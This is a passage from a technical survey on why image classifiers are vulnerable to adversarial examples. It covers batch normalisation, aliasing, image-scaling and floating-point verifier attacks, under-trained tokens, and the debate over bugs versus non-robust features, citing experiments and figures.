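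If Elimadi's explanation is right, the drop in superposition after adversarial training is not evidence that superposition caused the vulnerability. A network that discarded fragile textures would have fewer features to store, and so less superposition, even if overlap between features had never helped an attacker.

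## The case for faults in components, arithmetic and input processing

Some faults lie in parts that a developer could replace without changing the task or the training data. These faults are closer to ordinary bugs than overfitting or superposition are. A common rescaling layer and the steps that shrink images inside a network might help explain why ordinary image classifiers are so easy to fool. Careless image resizing, rounding errors and badly chosen vocabularies cause narrower failures.

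### Batch normalisation

During training, batch normalisation, or batch norm, subtracts each neuron's average output over the current batch of images, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The finished network replaces the batch statistics with averages stored during training. Batch norm usually makes training faster and more stable, so most modern image networks use it.

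*Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, 2019) compared networks with and without batch normalization after standard training. The L-infinity budgets were small, allowing each pixel to change by roughly four brightness steps for SVHN, two for CIFAR-10 and less than one for ImageNet.

| Network and dataset | Ordinary accuracy without | Ordinary accuracy with | Robust accuracy without | Robust accuracy with |
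|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG8, SVHN | 92.6% | 94.5% | 27.1% | 10% |
| VGG8, CIFAR-10 | 87.9% | 88.7% | 52.9% | 35.7% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 95.9% | 20.3% | 14.9% |
| VGG16, ImageNet (top five guesses) | 90.4% | 91.5% | 32.8% | 22.0% |

Batch norm raised ordinary accuracy by up to 2 points but lowered robust accuracy by 5 to 17 points. The WideResNet comparison may understate the effect, because the version "without" batch norm still had one batch norm layer.

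One explanation, proposed in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020), is that batch norm's stored averages come from unaltered images and no longer fit when an attacker shifts the inputs. This can't fully explain the vulnerability, because robustness also fell with three methods that rescale within each image and don't depend on the rest of the batch. In *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (Benz, Zhang and Kweon, 2020), a ResNet50 for CIFAR-10 had 29.2% robust accuracy without normalisation, 9.2% with batch norm and between 6.4% and 10.8% with the three alternatives, all at an L2 budget of 0.25.

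Benz and colleagues argue instead that normalisation makes networks rely more on non-robust features. They trained a ResNet18 on Ilyas and colleagues' random-label set, in which the perturbations carry nearly all the useful information. The network began to learn after about 25 epochs with batch norm, but never did better than guessing without it. They also built a dataset in which the robust features of each image pointed to one class and the non-robust features to another. The network without batch norm followed the robust features throughout training, while the one with batch norm followed them at first, in up to about 80% of its predictions, but later switched mostly to the non-robust ones.

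Ilyas and colleagues scale features in their definition of a useful feature, which suggests how this could happen. If a neuron passes on a faint feature, batch norm scales it up in much the same way, and magnifies an attacker's changes to it by the same factor. A network without batch norm could do the same with a large weight, but gradient descent would probably take longer to reach it. On this reading, batch norm is one of the reasons networks learn non-robust features, rather than a rival explanation for adversarial examples.

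Benz and colleagues also found that adversarial examples made with batch norm networks transfer worse than those made with networks without it. On ImageNet, examples made with a ResNet50 fooled a VGG19 71.6% of the time if the ResNet50 had batch norm and 87.0% if it did not. If networks with batch norm use more non-robust features, and shared non-robust features cause transfer, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, their examples should transfer better. Benz and colleagues conclude that robust features transfer better than non-robust ones, which is hard to reconcile with that account.

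In theory, batch norm could do much more damage than these experiments show. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) proved in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* that it can make a network's sensitivity grow exponentially with depth, even if no other operation in the network stretches distances. Their proof uses two nearly identical inputs, one with a very faint extra pattern that each normalisation magnifies. But they chose the weights to produce this effect, and random pairs of nearby inputs showed no such growth. The theorem also assumes that the network normalises with statistics of the inputs it is processing, whereas a trained network normally uses stored averages.

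### What removing batch norm achieves

Galloway and colleagues couldn't train standard VGG networks deeper than 13 layers without batch norm. *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers* (2024) found that removing it made networks more robust but noticeably less accurate on ordinary test images.

A penalty on large weights can also help. Galloway and colleagues enlarged handwritten digits to 56 by 56 pixels and attacked a small network with an L-infinity budget of 0.1. Without batch norm, the penalty raised robust accuracy from 53.2% to 87.9% and lowered ordinary accuracy by about half a percentage point. With batch norm, it raised robust accuracy from 8.6% to 66.2% and lowered ordinary accuracy by two points.

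In adversarial training, the effect of batch norm depends on whether the network trains on attacked images alone or on a mix of ordinary and attacked ones. Benz and colleagues found that batch norm made no difference to robust accuracy when a network trained only on attacked images, as expected if this training discards non-robust features anyway. In mixed training, the two kinds of image have different averages, so one set of stored averages fits neither well. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) replaced a ResNet50 with a version that rescales its weights instead of its outputs. In mixed training on ImageNet, this raised ordinary accuracy from 59.28% to 74.06% and robust accuracy at 8/255 from 13.57% to 23.56%.

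Batch norm layers can also help make a network robust. In *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022) took a network that had already had standard training and adversarially trained only its batch norm layers. This gave moderate robustness on CIFAR-10. The same procedure did not do so on a network with random weights, so the layers seem able to select the more robust features a network has already learned.

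### Downsampling inside the network

Image networks repeatedly shrink their internal representation, often by keeping only every second value in each direction. By the sampling theorem, a pattern needs more than two samples per cycle to be guaranteed a faithful capture. With fewer, a fine pattern can appear as a coarser one that wasn't in the original, an effect called aliasing.

Suppose an attacker alters a row of grey pixels, each with a brightness of 128, by adding 8 to every odd-numbered pixel and subtracting 8 from every even-numbered one. The average brightness is unchanged, but if the network keeps only the odd-numbered pixels, the whole row has a brightness of 136. Averaging neighbouring pixels first would cancel the pattern and keep the row at 128.

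*Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proposes that attackers exploit the distortions of aliasing. It identifies three operations that can cause aliasing: discarding values, keeping only the largest value in each neighbourhood (max-pooling), and applying a ReLU. Batch norm and ordinary convolutions can't cause it, so aliasing would be a separate fault from any in those components.

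The evidence is mostly correlational. *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (2023) describes earlier work which found that adversarially robust networks show less aliasing in their downsampling layers. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (2022) found that aliasing increased when one-step adversarial training collapsed into catastrophic overfitting, and proposed removing the finest patterns before each downsampling step. But adversarial training might reduce aliasing only as a by-product of teaching networks to ignore fine detail. A filter that prevents aliasing also discards faint textures, so either change could explain a gain in robustness.

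Aliasing may also destroy less information than the sampling theorem suggests. *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing* (2021) points out that the theorem gives a sufficient but not necessary condition for recovering a signal. A network processes many filtered copies of an image in parallel, and patterns that are indistinguishable in a single copy may be distinguishable when the copies are combined.

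### Resizing before the network

Most image networks accept only one input size, so software shrinks larger photographs first. Common default methods use only a small fraction of the original pixels. Nearest-neighbour scaling, the simplest method, keeps one pixel in every block of 100 when it shrinks a photograph from 3,000 by 3,000 pixels to 300 by 300. An attacker who changes those pixels, 1% of the photograph, can determine the entire image the network receives.

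*Adversarial RAW* (2022) shows a picture of a dog that becomes a cat when software shrinks it. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) produced a similar switch with the default resizing settings of TensorFlow, a major machine-learning framework. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) also examined the scaling libraries behind two other major frameworks, PyTorch and Caffe.

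These images only loosely fit the definition of an adversarial example, because the few altered pixels may change by almost their full range, far beyond a budget of 8/255, and the network correctly classifies the cat it receives. The fault is entirely in the resizing, so fixing that step is enough. If the software averages every pixel in each block, an attacker who alters one pixel in 100 can move the average by at most 1% of the brightness range. Operators can also check images for manipulation. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) describes two detection methods, one of which is to shrink an image, enlarge it again and compare the result with the original.

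### When rounding breaks a proof

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no adversarial example exists within a given distance of an image. Most verifiers assume the network computes with real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which comes to 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 comes to 1 in both. The same network can therefore give slightly different scores on different hardware. If the correct class leads by a millionth in the proof, a rounding error of two millionths can change the predicted class.

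Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned this gap into an attack on adversarially trained networks:

1. Darken a photograph until the verifier can only just prove that the network is robust around it.
2. Use the verifier to find the image within the budget on which the correct class wins by the least.
3. Make random changes of up to 0.0000002 to small patches of that image, keeping those that lower the margin, until rounding errors flip the answer.

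They tried the attack on 32 images from each of two datasets, against five implementations of the same calculations, for 320 cases in all. It succeeded in 82 cases, 66 of them on CIFAR-10, and it beat every implementation at least once on each dataset.

Rounding errors are much too small to explain ordinary adversarial examples. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied a verifier that compares a network's margin with its maximum sensitivity. For three normally trained networks, Murray found incorrect proofs only at L2 perturbation budgets of about 0.000002 or less. A search at the usual budgets found no test image with an incorrect proof.

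The danger is greater if an attacker supplies the network. Murray added a million to the output of every neuron in one layer of a digit classifier and cancelled it in the next. This changes almost nothing in real arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers cause rounding errors. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the verifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images, but Murray found adversarial examples for 24 of these. With a similar change to a CIFAR-10 network, 7.9% of the certificates were wrong. The verifier calculated with exact fractions, but this didn't help because the errors arose in the network. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or order of the calculations and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier the team tested.

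### The price of sound arithmetic

A sound verifier has to allow for the worst rounding error at every input within the budget. Murray's method subtracts a bound on this error from the margin, so it certifies fewer images. On handwritten digits, the share of images that were both correctly classified and certified fell only from 95.40% to 95.17%. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, or to 27.52% when Murray tightened the bound by comparing the network with a 64-bit version. Each check took milliseconds. The allowance did not reduce this share in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic the method could certify no images.

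Other approaches need more computing resources or are less reliable. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general-purpose software verifiers on 912 tasks. In one setting, the verifier CBMC gave 371 correct verdicts and 121 wrong ones. Another, ESBMC, gave no wrong verdicts but solved only 162 tasks and ran out of time or memory on the rest.

Jia and Rinard suggest changing the network instead. If all its weights and activations are multiples of fixed steps that are large compared with any rounding error, the program can round each result back to the exact value. The proof then holds for the program, although researchers know less about training such networks to be robust.

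### Tokens that training missed

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build the vocabulary before training the model, sometimes from different text. A string can therefore be common enough in that text to get its own token but almost absent from the training data. One example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins wrote about in 2023. When such a token appears in a prompt, the model may fail to repeat it or produce unrelated text.

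The cause is similar to that of the fault with black border pixels, whose weights never change. A model represents each token by a list of numbers. When a token rarely appears in the training data, its numbers stay close to their random starting values, or shrink towards zero if training penalises large weights. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) uses these patterns to find under-trained tokens automatically, without trying every token in a prompt. A developer can then remove them from the vocabulary, block them in user input or train the model on more text that contains them.

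An odd token is a visible change to the input, so it doesn't meet the usual definition of an adversarial example. But it is an unusually clear case of a bug, because the model had almost no data from which to learn a useful pattern.

### Can one component be the whole cause?

Engstrom and colleagues argue that no standard ingredient of training can be fully responsible for adversarial examples. Their main counterexample is the robust dataset, which made networks with batch norm and the ResNet design much more robust even under standard training. Nakkiran's correctly labeled black and white squares are another counterexample.

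The argument doesn't show that components are harmless on ordinary photographs, where Galloway and colleagues measured a clear effect. A component could do harm only in combination with certain data. Benz and colleagues' explanation, that batch norm helps networks learn fragile patterns, predicts the same result, because batch norm should do little damage once most of those patterns are filtered out. The robust dataset also makes networks only partly robust, and faulty components could account for some of the remaining vulnerability.

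The argument also doesn't cover every fault. CIFAR-10 images are already the right size and image networks have no vocabulary, so the experiment doesn't test for faults caused by resizing or under-trained tokens.

Benz and colleagues found that a ResNet50 was more robust without batch norm. When they allowed changes of a single brightness step to ImageNet photographs, its robust accuracy was 0.53% with batch norm and 2.17% without it.

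## How to tell features from bugs, and how common each is

Any count of bugs and features depends on the definition of a feature, and researchers have not agreed on one. The formal definition is so broad that it includes some patterns that are really bugs. The relabelling experiments are stricter, but they test thousands of perturbations at once and so cannot classify individual adversarial examples. A measure from January 2026 can classify individual examples, although it counts a fault that several networks share as a feature. Its results suggest that ordinary attacks exploit mostly bugs at very small perturbation budgets and hardly any at the conventional 8/255.

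### The trouble with the definition

Nakkiran calls Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a non-robust feature "vacuous", because every robust feature has a non-robust twin that agrees with it on all real data. In the example of the black and white squares, every pixel value in a real image lies within 0.1 of +1 or −1. One robust feature adds up the values and returns +1 for a white image and −1 for a black one. Its twin returns the same answer when all the values lie within those ranges and the opposite answer otherwise, so both features predict the labels of real images equally well. But an attacker can reverse the twin's answer by pushing a single value out of range, and among 3,072 random values, the one nearest an edge is typically only about 0.00003 away from it.

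Even the squares have a non-robust feature by this definition, although nothing about black and white images is fragile. Nakkiran would prefer a definition that depends only on the geometry of the data, not on the choice of classifiers or the training sample, but knows of no satisfactory one. The looseness of the definition matters for the main dispute because, if an attacker can reliably reverse the output of an accurate two-class network, that output is itself a useful, non-robust feature. The claim that vulnerable networks rely on such features is therefore close to being true by definition.

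Goh found a less artificial difficulty. For a feature that is a weighted sum of the input values, usefulness under attack splits into two terms:

usefulness under attack = usefulness − ε × (size of the weights / spread of the feature)

The spread is the feature's standard deviation over the data. The size of the weights is the sum of their absolute values for L-infinity attacks and their L2 length for L2 attacks. A feature fails when the second term exceeds the first, and large weights on pure noise can cause this.

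Suppose one coordinate is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and another is random noise, unrelated to the class, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Let a feature be the first coordinate plus 50 times the noise. Its sign gives the right class about 98% of the time, and its usefulness is 0.89. An attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.1 can lower the usefulness by 0.1 × 51/1.12, or about 4.6, to about −3.7. All the feature's information about the class comes from the first coordinate, which is robust, but the noise coordinate causes nearly all the fragility. A network that relied on this feature would have a bug, because it would put a large weight on something irrelevant, yet by the definition the feature is useful and non-robust. Goh built such mixtures from real patterns in CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs.

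Engstrom and colleagues accepted the point about the definition but replied that their shifted-label experiment rules out such mixtures as the explanation for their results. Suppose an attacker turns cats into "dogs" by changing the noise, and a new network trains on the altered images labelled "dog". The first coordinate is still close to +1 in these images, so the network learns that +1 means "dog" and misclassifies real cats. The same test rules out the artificial feature for the squares, because a network trained on white images labelled "black" would classify real white images as black. Networks trained on the shifted-label CIFAR-10 set classified many real photographs correctly, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that were both fragile and informative.

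Ilyas and colleagues therefore say that their experiments support a stronger claim than their definitions can express. Goh agrees that the experiments separate the two cases and says that finding a definition that does so is an open problem. The best available criterion is a practical one, that a set of perturbations contains useful features if a new network can learn the real classes from it.

### Useful for which task?

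Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one that studied feature averaging, argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that even this criterion is too weak. They compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in training images so that a network associates it with a class. Such a pattern can be useful for classification without describing the object. They propose that a real feature should also help networks that learn in other ways.

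They tried three methods that train without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image and different outputs for different images. Masked-image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove added noise. After training each network on a version of Ilyas and colleagues' robust or non-robust dataset, they used labels to fit a linear classifier to its internal outputs, then tested the classifier on ordinary images. The table gives each accuracy as a fraction of the accuracy the same method reached with the original training images. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

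| Training images | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked-image | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust | 0.880 | 0.791 | 0.896 | 0.831 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust | 0.914 | 0.433 | 0.307 | 0.512 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, robust | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.691 | 0.861 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust | 0.645 | 0.074 | 0.134 | 0.141 |

The non-robust CIFAR-10 images were about as useful as the robust ones for training with labels, but far less useful for training without them. Without labels on Tiny-ImageNet, they were nearly useless. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

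The comparison with a backdoor fails in one respect. A planted pattern predicts the label only in images where someone has planted it, but the supervised network kept 91% of its usual accuracy on unaltered photographs, so whatever it learned from the non-robust images must also occur in real ones.

The low scores also have a simpler explanation. A non-robust image looks like the random photograph it started from, and only a faint perturbation, with an L2 length of at most 0.5, matches the label. Suppose the photograph shows a dog and the label is "cat". A network trained to fill in hidden patches does best by learning about dogs, and has no training signal that directs it to the faint pattern. Diffusion training adds noise that can hide the pattern completely. The linear classifier must then predict "cat" from outputs that mostly describe a dog. The robust images don't have this problem,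 because their visible content matches their labels. So the experiment shows that non-robust features are hard to discover without labels, but not that they are useless for predicting labels.

Still, the results show that these features depend on the task. When the researchers extracted non-robust features from a contrastively trained network instead, contrastive learning on the resulting images gave 60.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but supervised learning gave only 18.7%, even though it had the labels. Li and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks of three different designs, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same.

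All four methods produced fragile networks. After training on the original CIFAR-10 images, none had more than 3.4% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. Each method thus seems to lead to its own fragile patterns, which fits Engstrom and colleagues' remark that a dataset may contain useful features that a given network never learns. Because these patterns predict the labels of new photographs, "specific to the task" describes them better than "not real". Transfer between supervised networks is therefore weak evidence about which patterns a network trained differently would use.

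### A score for each adversarial example

Crawford and colleagues use transfer to judge adversarial examples one at a time. Their score for an adversarial example works as follows:

1. Train four more networks in the same way as the attacked one, from different starting weights, and average their output probabilities.
2. Compute how much this average differs between the original image and the adversarial one, using the Jensen–Shannon distance. On its usual scale, this is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for probabilities that don't overlap at all.
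3. Divide by the average distance between ordinary images of the two classes involved.

If an attack makes a network classify a cat as a deer, a score of 1 means that the four other networks detect as much change as between a real cat and a real deer. A score near 0 means that they detect almost no change, so the attack has probably exploited a flaw specific to the attacked network.

The scale is stricter than it looks. Suppose the ensemble is completely certain about ordinary cats and deer. The scores for an adversarial cat are then:

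| Ensemble's output after the attack | Score |
|---|---|
| 98% cat, 2% deer | 0.10 |
| 90% cat, 10% deer | 0.23 |
| 50% cat, 50% deer | 0.56 |
| 10% cat, 90% deer | 0.87 |

An example can therefore score well above 0.10 without fooling the other networks. Crawford and colleagues count the examples that score below 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, all of which barely affect the ensemble.

They used 100 steps of targeted PGD to attack a ResNet50 with standard training on CIFAR-10, and scored only the attacks that changed the network's prediction.

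| L-infinity budget | Score below 0.10 | Score below 0.05 | Score below 0.01 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 51.4% | 23.1% | 66.5% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 32.3% | 14.3% | 3.7% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 10.4% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

At the smallest budget, nearly two thirds of successful attacks hardly affected the other networks. At 8/255, almost every attack affected them. On SVHN, the photographs of house numbers, the share of successful attacks below 0.10 fell more slowly, from 34.7% at 3/255 to 10.3% at 8/255 and 1.2% at 16/255.

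These shares can mislead because the attack succeeds much less often at small budgets. The ResNet50 classified 94.1% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the attack changed a correct answer on about 28% of test images at 1/255 and 90% at 3/255. Examples that score below 0.10 therefore make up roughly 18% of all test images at 1/255 and 36% at 3/255, but they almost vanish at larger budgets.

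Bugs still exist at larger budgets. Any perturbation that fits within 3/255 also fits within 8/255, and Nakkiran's ensemble attack found a bug near almost every image there. But PGD keeps pushing towards the target class after the network's prediction has changed, so a perturbation that starts as a quirk of one network can gain useful patterns as the budget allows. A high score at 8/255 therefore shows that the finished perturbation contains something the other networks respond to, but the attack may not have needed it to fool the first network.

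Crawford and colleagues also estimated how large a perturbation has to be to exploit features. Using gradients from the ensemble alone, they looked for the smallest change that fooled the attacked network. On CIFAR-10, the average size was 0.013 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 3.3/255. The share of bugs starts to fall steeply at roughly this size, so the two measurements support each other. A possible reason is that PGD uses bugs when the budget is too small to reverse a useful feature, and otherwise mostly follows the features, because they shape the loss over much wider regions.

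### Faults that several networks share

The score depends on the assumption that networks which differ only in their starting weights learn nearly the same boundaries between classes. If so, whatever changes one network's output but not the others' is a quirk of that network. Crawford and colleagues cite earlier evidence for this assumption in convolutional networks but warn that it may fail where training runs vary a lot. Katzir and Elovici's 101 networks, which also differed only in their starting weights, often classified adversarial examples differently. A useful pattern that only one network has learned would get a low score and look like a bug.

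The opposite error, mistaking a shared fault for a feature, is probably more serious. All five networks have the same design and train on the same photographs. If they all memorise the same mislabelled picture, an attack that moves an image towards that picture will change all five outputs, and the score will be high. Interference between features could also be similar across networks and produce a high score.

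A low score is therefore reasonable evidence of a bug in the narrow sense, a blind spot of one set of weights. A high score is weaker evidence of a feature, because networks can also have overfitting and other faults in common. If bugs are defined broadly to include those faults, their share may be much higher than 0.2% at 8/255. Middling scores are also hard to interpret, since only about half of Nakkiran's ordinary PGD examples transferred at the same budget.

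The relabelling experiments support the score at its extremes, since new networks learned real classes from ordinary PGD perturbations but not from ones built to leave an ensemble's predictions unchanged. A finer check would sort ordinary PGD examples by score, train a new network on each group, and measure how well each network classifies real photographs. Training the ensemble's members on separate sets of photographs would also help, because they would then memorise different mistakes.

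### Which kind does each training method remove?

The score also lets researchers compare how training methods affect the two weaknesses. The table shows what share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks scored below 0.10. Empty cells are combinations for which Crawford and colleagues gave no figure.

| L-infinity budget | Standard training | Sharpness-aware minimisation | Standard training on the robust dataset | Adversarial training |
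|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | | |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | 40.3% | |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 30.9% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 9.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | | | | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | | | | 3.5% |

At 5/255, low-scoring examples made up about 4% of all test images for the adversarially trained network, compared with about 14% for the standard one. They were rarer because far fewer attacks succeeded. The attack changed a correct answer on about 9% of test images for the adversarially trained network and 93% for the standard one. Among successful attacks, however, bugs were more common after adversarial training. At 8/255, 36.6% of successful attacks scored below 0.10, compared with 0.2% for standard training.

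Adversarial training also raised the average perturbation needed to exploit features from about 3.3/255 to 13/255. Exploiting either bugs or features thus takes a larger perturbation than before, and the switch from bugs to features happens at a larger perturbation size. At 8/255, features are still hard to reverse in an adversarially trained network, so bugs make up a larger share of the few attacks that work.

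Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) affects the two weaknesses differently. At each training step, it finds the small change to the network's *weights* that would raise the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at that point. This favours solutions where the loss stays low if the weights change slightly. Adversarial training works the same way but changes the inputs instead of the weights. Networks trained with SAM resist very small attacks, so other researchers had suggested that SAM also leads networks to learn more robust features.

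Crawford and colleagues found otherwise. At a budget of 1/255, SAM raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% and reduced the share of low-scoring attacks from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average change needed to exploit features stayed at about 3.3/255, and the benefit disappeared once the budget was large enough to exploit them. Robust accuracy was only 7.5% at 3/255 and 0.7% at 5/255, the same as with standard training. On SVHN, SAM raised robust accuracy at 3/255 from 47.7% to 64.0%, but the features became, if anything, slightly more fragile.

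This is some of the best evidence that bugs and features are separate weaknesses, because a change in training reduced one and left the other unchanged. But the fall in low scores may exaggerate the effect, because each ensemble's networks were trained in the same way as the attacked one. If SAM makes networks more alike, they will share more of their faults, and attacks on those faults will score higher. The gain in robust accuracy shows that some of the protection is real, but not how much of the fall it explains.

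Crawford and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual adversarial examples. Small random changes to the image quickly raised the loss on the target label if the example was a bug, but if it used features, the loss changed about as gradually as around an ordinary photograph. They therefore suspect that bugs arise where the boundary between classes is sharp, which would explain why a method that penalises sharpness protects against bugs.

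### Why robust datasets give so little robustness

At a perturbation size of 8/255, Crawford and colleagues found 2.0% robust accuracy for the robust dataset and 61.6% for adversarial training. The gap may arise because the dataset removes non-robust features but does nothing about bugs. Li and colleagues similarly argued that robust features alone may not make a network robust, and that the network's own faults must also be addressed.

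However, at 8/255, only 9.6% of successful attacks on the network trained on the robust dataset scored below 0.10, so few of them look like bugs. Crawford and colleagues conclude that non-robust features had returned. To test this further, they used the network to build a second robust dataset by the same procedure. Images in the first dataset visibly resembled the classes on their labels, but those in the second mostly looked like the random photographs they had started from, as images in the non-robust dataset do. The network evidently relied on patterns that people cannot recognise.

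Crawford and colleagues' explanation is that a robust feature can consist of many useful but fragile ones. The outline of a cat, for example, consists of many short edges. A robust network might respond to the whole outline, which a small perturbation cannot erase, but a new network with standard training might rely on a few edges that such a perturbation can erase. Training on the images does not ensure that the new network uses the whole outline, because the features a network uses also depend on how it processes them.

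The explanation is plausible, but the single robust network used to rewrite every image may leave traces of its own that happen to predict the labels. All the members of the ensemble trained on these rewritten images, so they would all learn the traces, and an attack that exploited them would get a high score. Scoring the same attacks with an ensemble trained on the original photographs would show whether the returning patterns exist in those photographs.

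Researchers have also disputed whether the partial robustness is real. Li and colleagues first reported that a network trained on a robust dataset had 15.71% robust accuracy under PGD at an L2 budget of 0.5, but only 3.65% under AutoAttack, which suggested that PGD had greatly overestimated its robustness. A later revision put the AutoAttack figure at 18.93%, not far below the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues had measured with PGD. In one comparison, adding random flips and crops during training raised robust accuracy from 8.24% to 19.49%, but ordinary accuracy only from 77.82% to 81.79%. The robust dataset therefore has a real effect at small budgets, but the effect depends heavily on how the new network is trained.

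The robustness gained from a robust dataset also seems to depend on labels. When Li and colleagues trained networks without labels on such a dataset, robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 barely changed. Contrastive learning reached 0.23%, compared with 0.22% on the original images, and the other two methods stayed below 3%. This may be because the rewritten images still contain fragile patterns from the photographs they started from, but these patterns no longer predict the label. Using them therefore doesn't help in supervised training, but a network trained without labels can still learn them.

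### How much room an attacker has

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets", which suggests small, isolated regions where a network fails. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the regions around 100 CIFAR-10 test images that their networks classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the smallest L2 change that altered the predicted class, then for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, then at right angles to both, and so on.

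They found 50 such directions for every image. The table shows how many of the 100 images a ResNet-50 misclassified when the attacker could move an image only along one of these directions.

| Training and L2 budget | 1st direction | 2nd direction | 5th direction | 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 0.1 | 46 | 34 | 17 | 12 |
| Standard, 0.25 | 98 | 95 | 92 | 89 |
| Standard, 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
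| Adversarial, 0.5 | 28 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Adversarial, 1.0 | 60 | 40 | 28 | 19 |

An attacker barred from using the nine easiest directions would still succeed on 89 of the 100 images with a budget of 0.25. Paiton and colleagues also drew random combinations of the 50 directions and found that the distance to the boundary usually changed smoothly between them. The distance grew slowly as they added directions. A second, larger architecture gave similar results. They conclude that boundaries run close to an image across large, continuous regions, which contradicts the idea that adversarial examples are isolated.

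The decision boundaries of networks with standard training also tended to curve away from nearby ordinary images rather than jut towards them in spikes. Adversarial training flattened the boundaries and moved them further from the images.

These measurements probably make the regions look somewhat closer than they are, because they exclude random combinations for which the boundary lay outside the permitted range of pixel values. For the standard network, this could exclude as many as 60% of the combinations. The results also vary between datasets. With handwritten digits, the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the images.

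Szegedy and colleagues observed that random noise rarely finds adversarial examples. This can be true even if the adversarial regions are large. Fifty directions give an attacker plenty of room, but they are only 1.6% of the 3,072 available, so a random change typically has only about an eighth of its length inside the region they span (√(50/3072) ≈ 0.13).

The result also does not rule out bugs, because a single network's fault can extend over a wide region, and Paiton and colleagues did not test whether the same regions fool other networks. The distances are weak evidence that many of these regions are bugs. In Crawford and colleagues' experiments, exploiting features on CIFAR-10 required an average L2 change of 0.38, whereas Paiton and colleagues could change the network's answer for 98 of 100 images with a change of 0.25. The comparison is rough, because the networks and attacks differed,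 and an attack that follows only the ensemble's gradients is not the most efficient one against a given network.

If the nearby regions include many bugs, those bugs are not isolated, but they may still be thin. Crawford and colleagues found that small random changes quickly disrupt a bug, and such changes lie almost entirely outside the 50 directions in which the boundary is close. A blind spot of this kind would be shaped like a sheet, wide in some directions and very narrow in most others.

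## Would a network without these faults be robust?

Researchers disagree about whether a network with no bugs would be robust. Engstrom and colleagues expect adversarial examples to persist, because non-robust features would remain. Others expect them to persist because, in high dimensions, even a tiny error rate puts a mistake close to almost every input. A third view is that the network would be robust whenever the data allow a robust classifier and training finds it. This view fits the evidence best, but its second condition is hard to meet. Convolutional networks have failed to learn a robust classifier even on data built so that one exists.

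### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

*Adversarial Spheres* tests the geometric argument cleanly, because Gilmer and colleagues could generate unlimited data with exact labels. Each input is a list of 500 numbers, or a point in 500-dimensional space. One class lies on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, and the points are spread evenly over each sphere. A point's distance from the centre therefore determines its class.

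Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, each used once. It made no errors on 20 million new points, so they estimated that its error rate was below one in ten million. They then attacked it with a version of PGD that returned the point to its own sphere after every step, so that its true class could not change. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

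Such rare errors can be so close to most points because of the shape of a high-dimensional sphere:

1. Among all error regions that cover a given share of the sphere, a round cap is the furthest from the other points on average.
2. Any one coordinate of a random point follows roughly a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√500, or about 0.045.
3. A cap that covers one ten-millionth of the sphere therefore begins 5.2 standard deviations from the equator, at a height of 0.23.
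4. Nearly all points are close to the equator, so their average distance from the cap is also about 0.23.

In general, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

| Error rate on the inner sphere | Largest possible average distance to an error |
|---|---|
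| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
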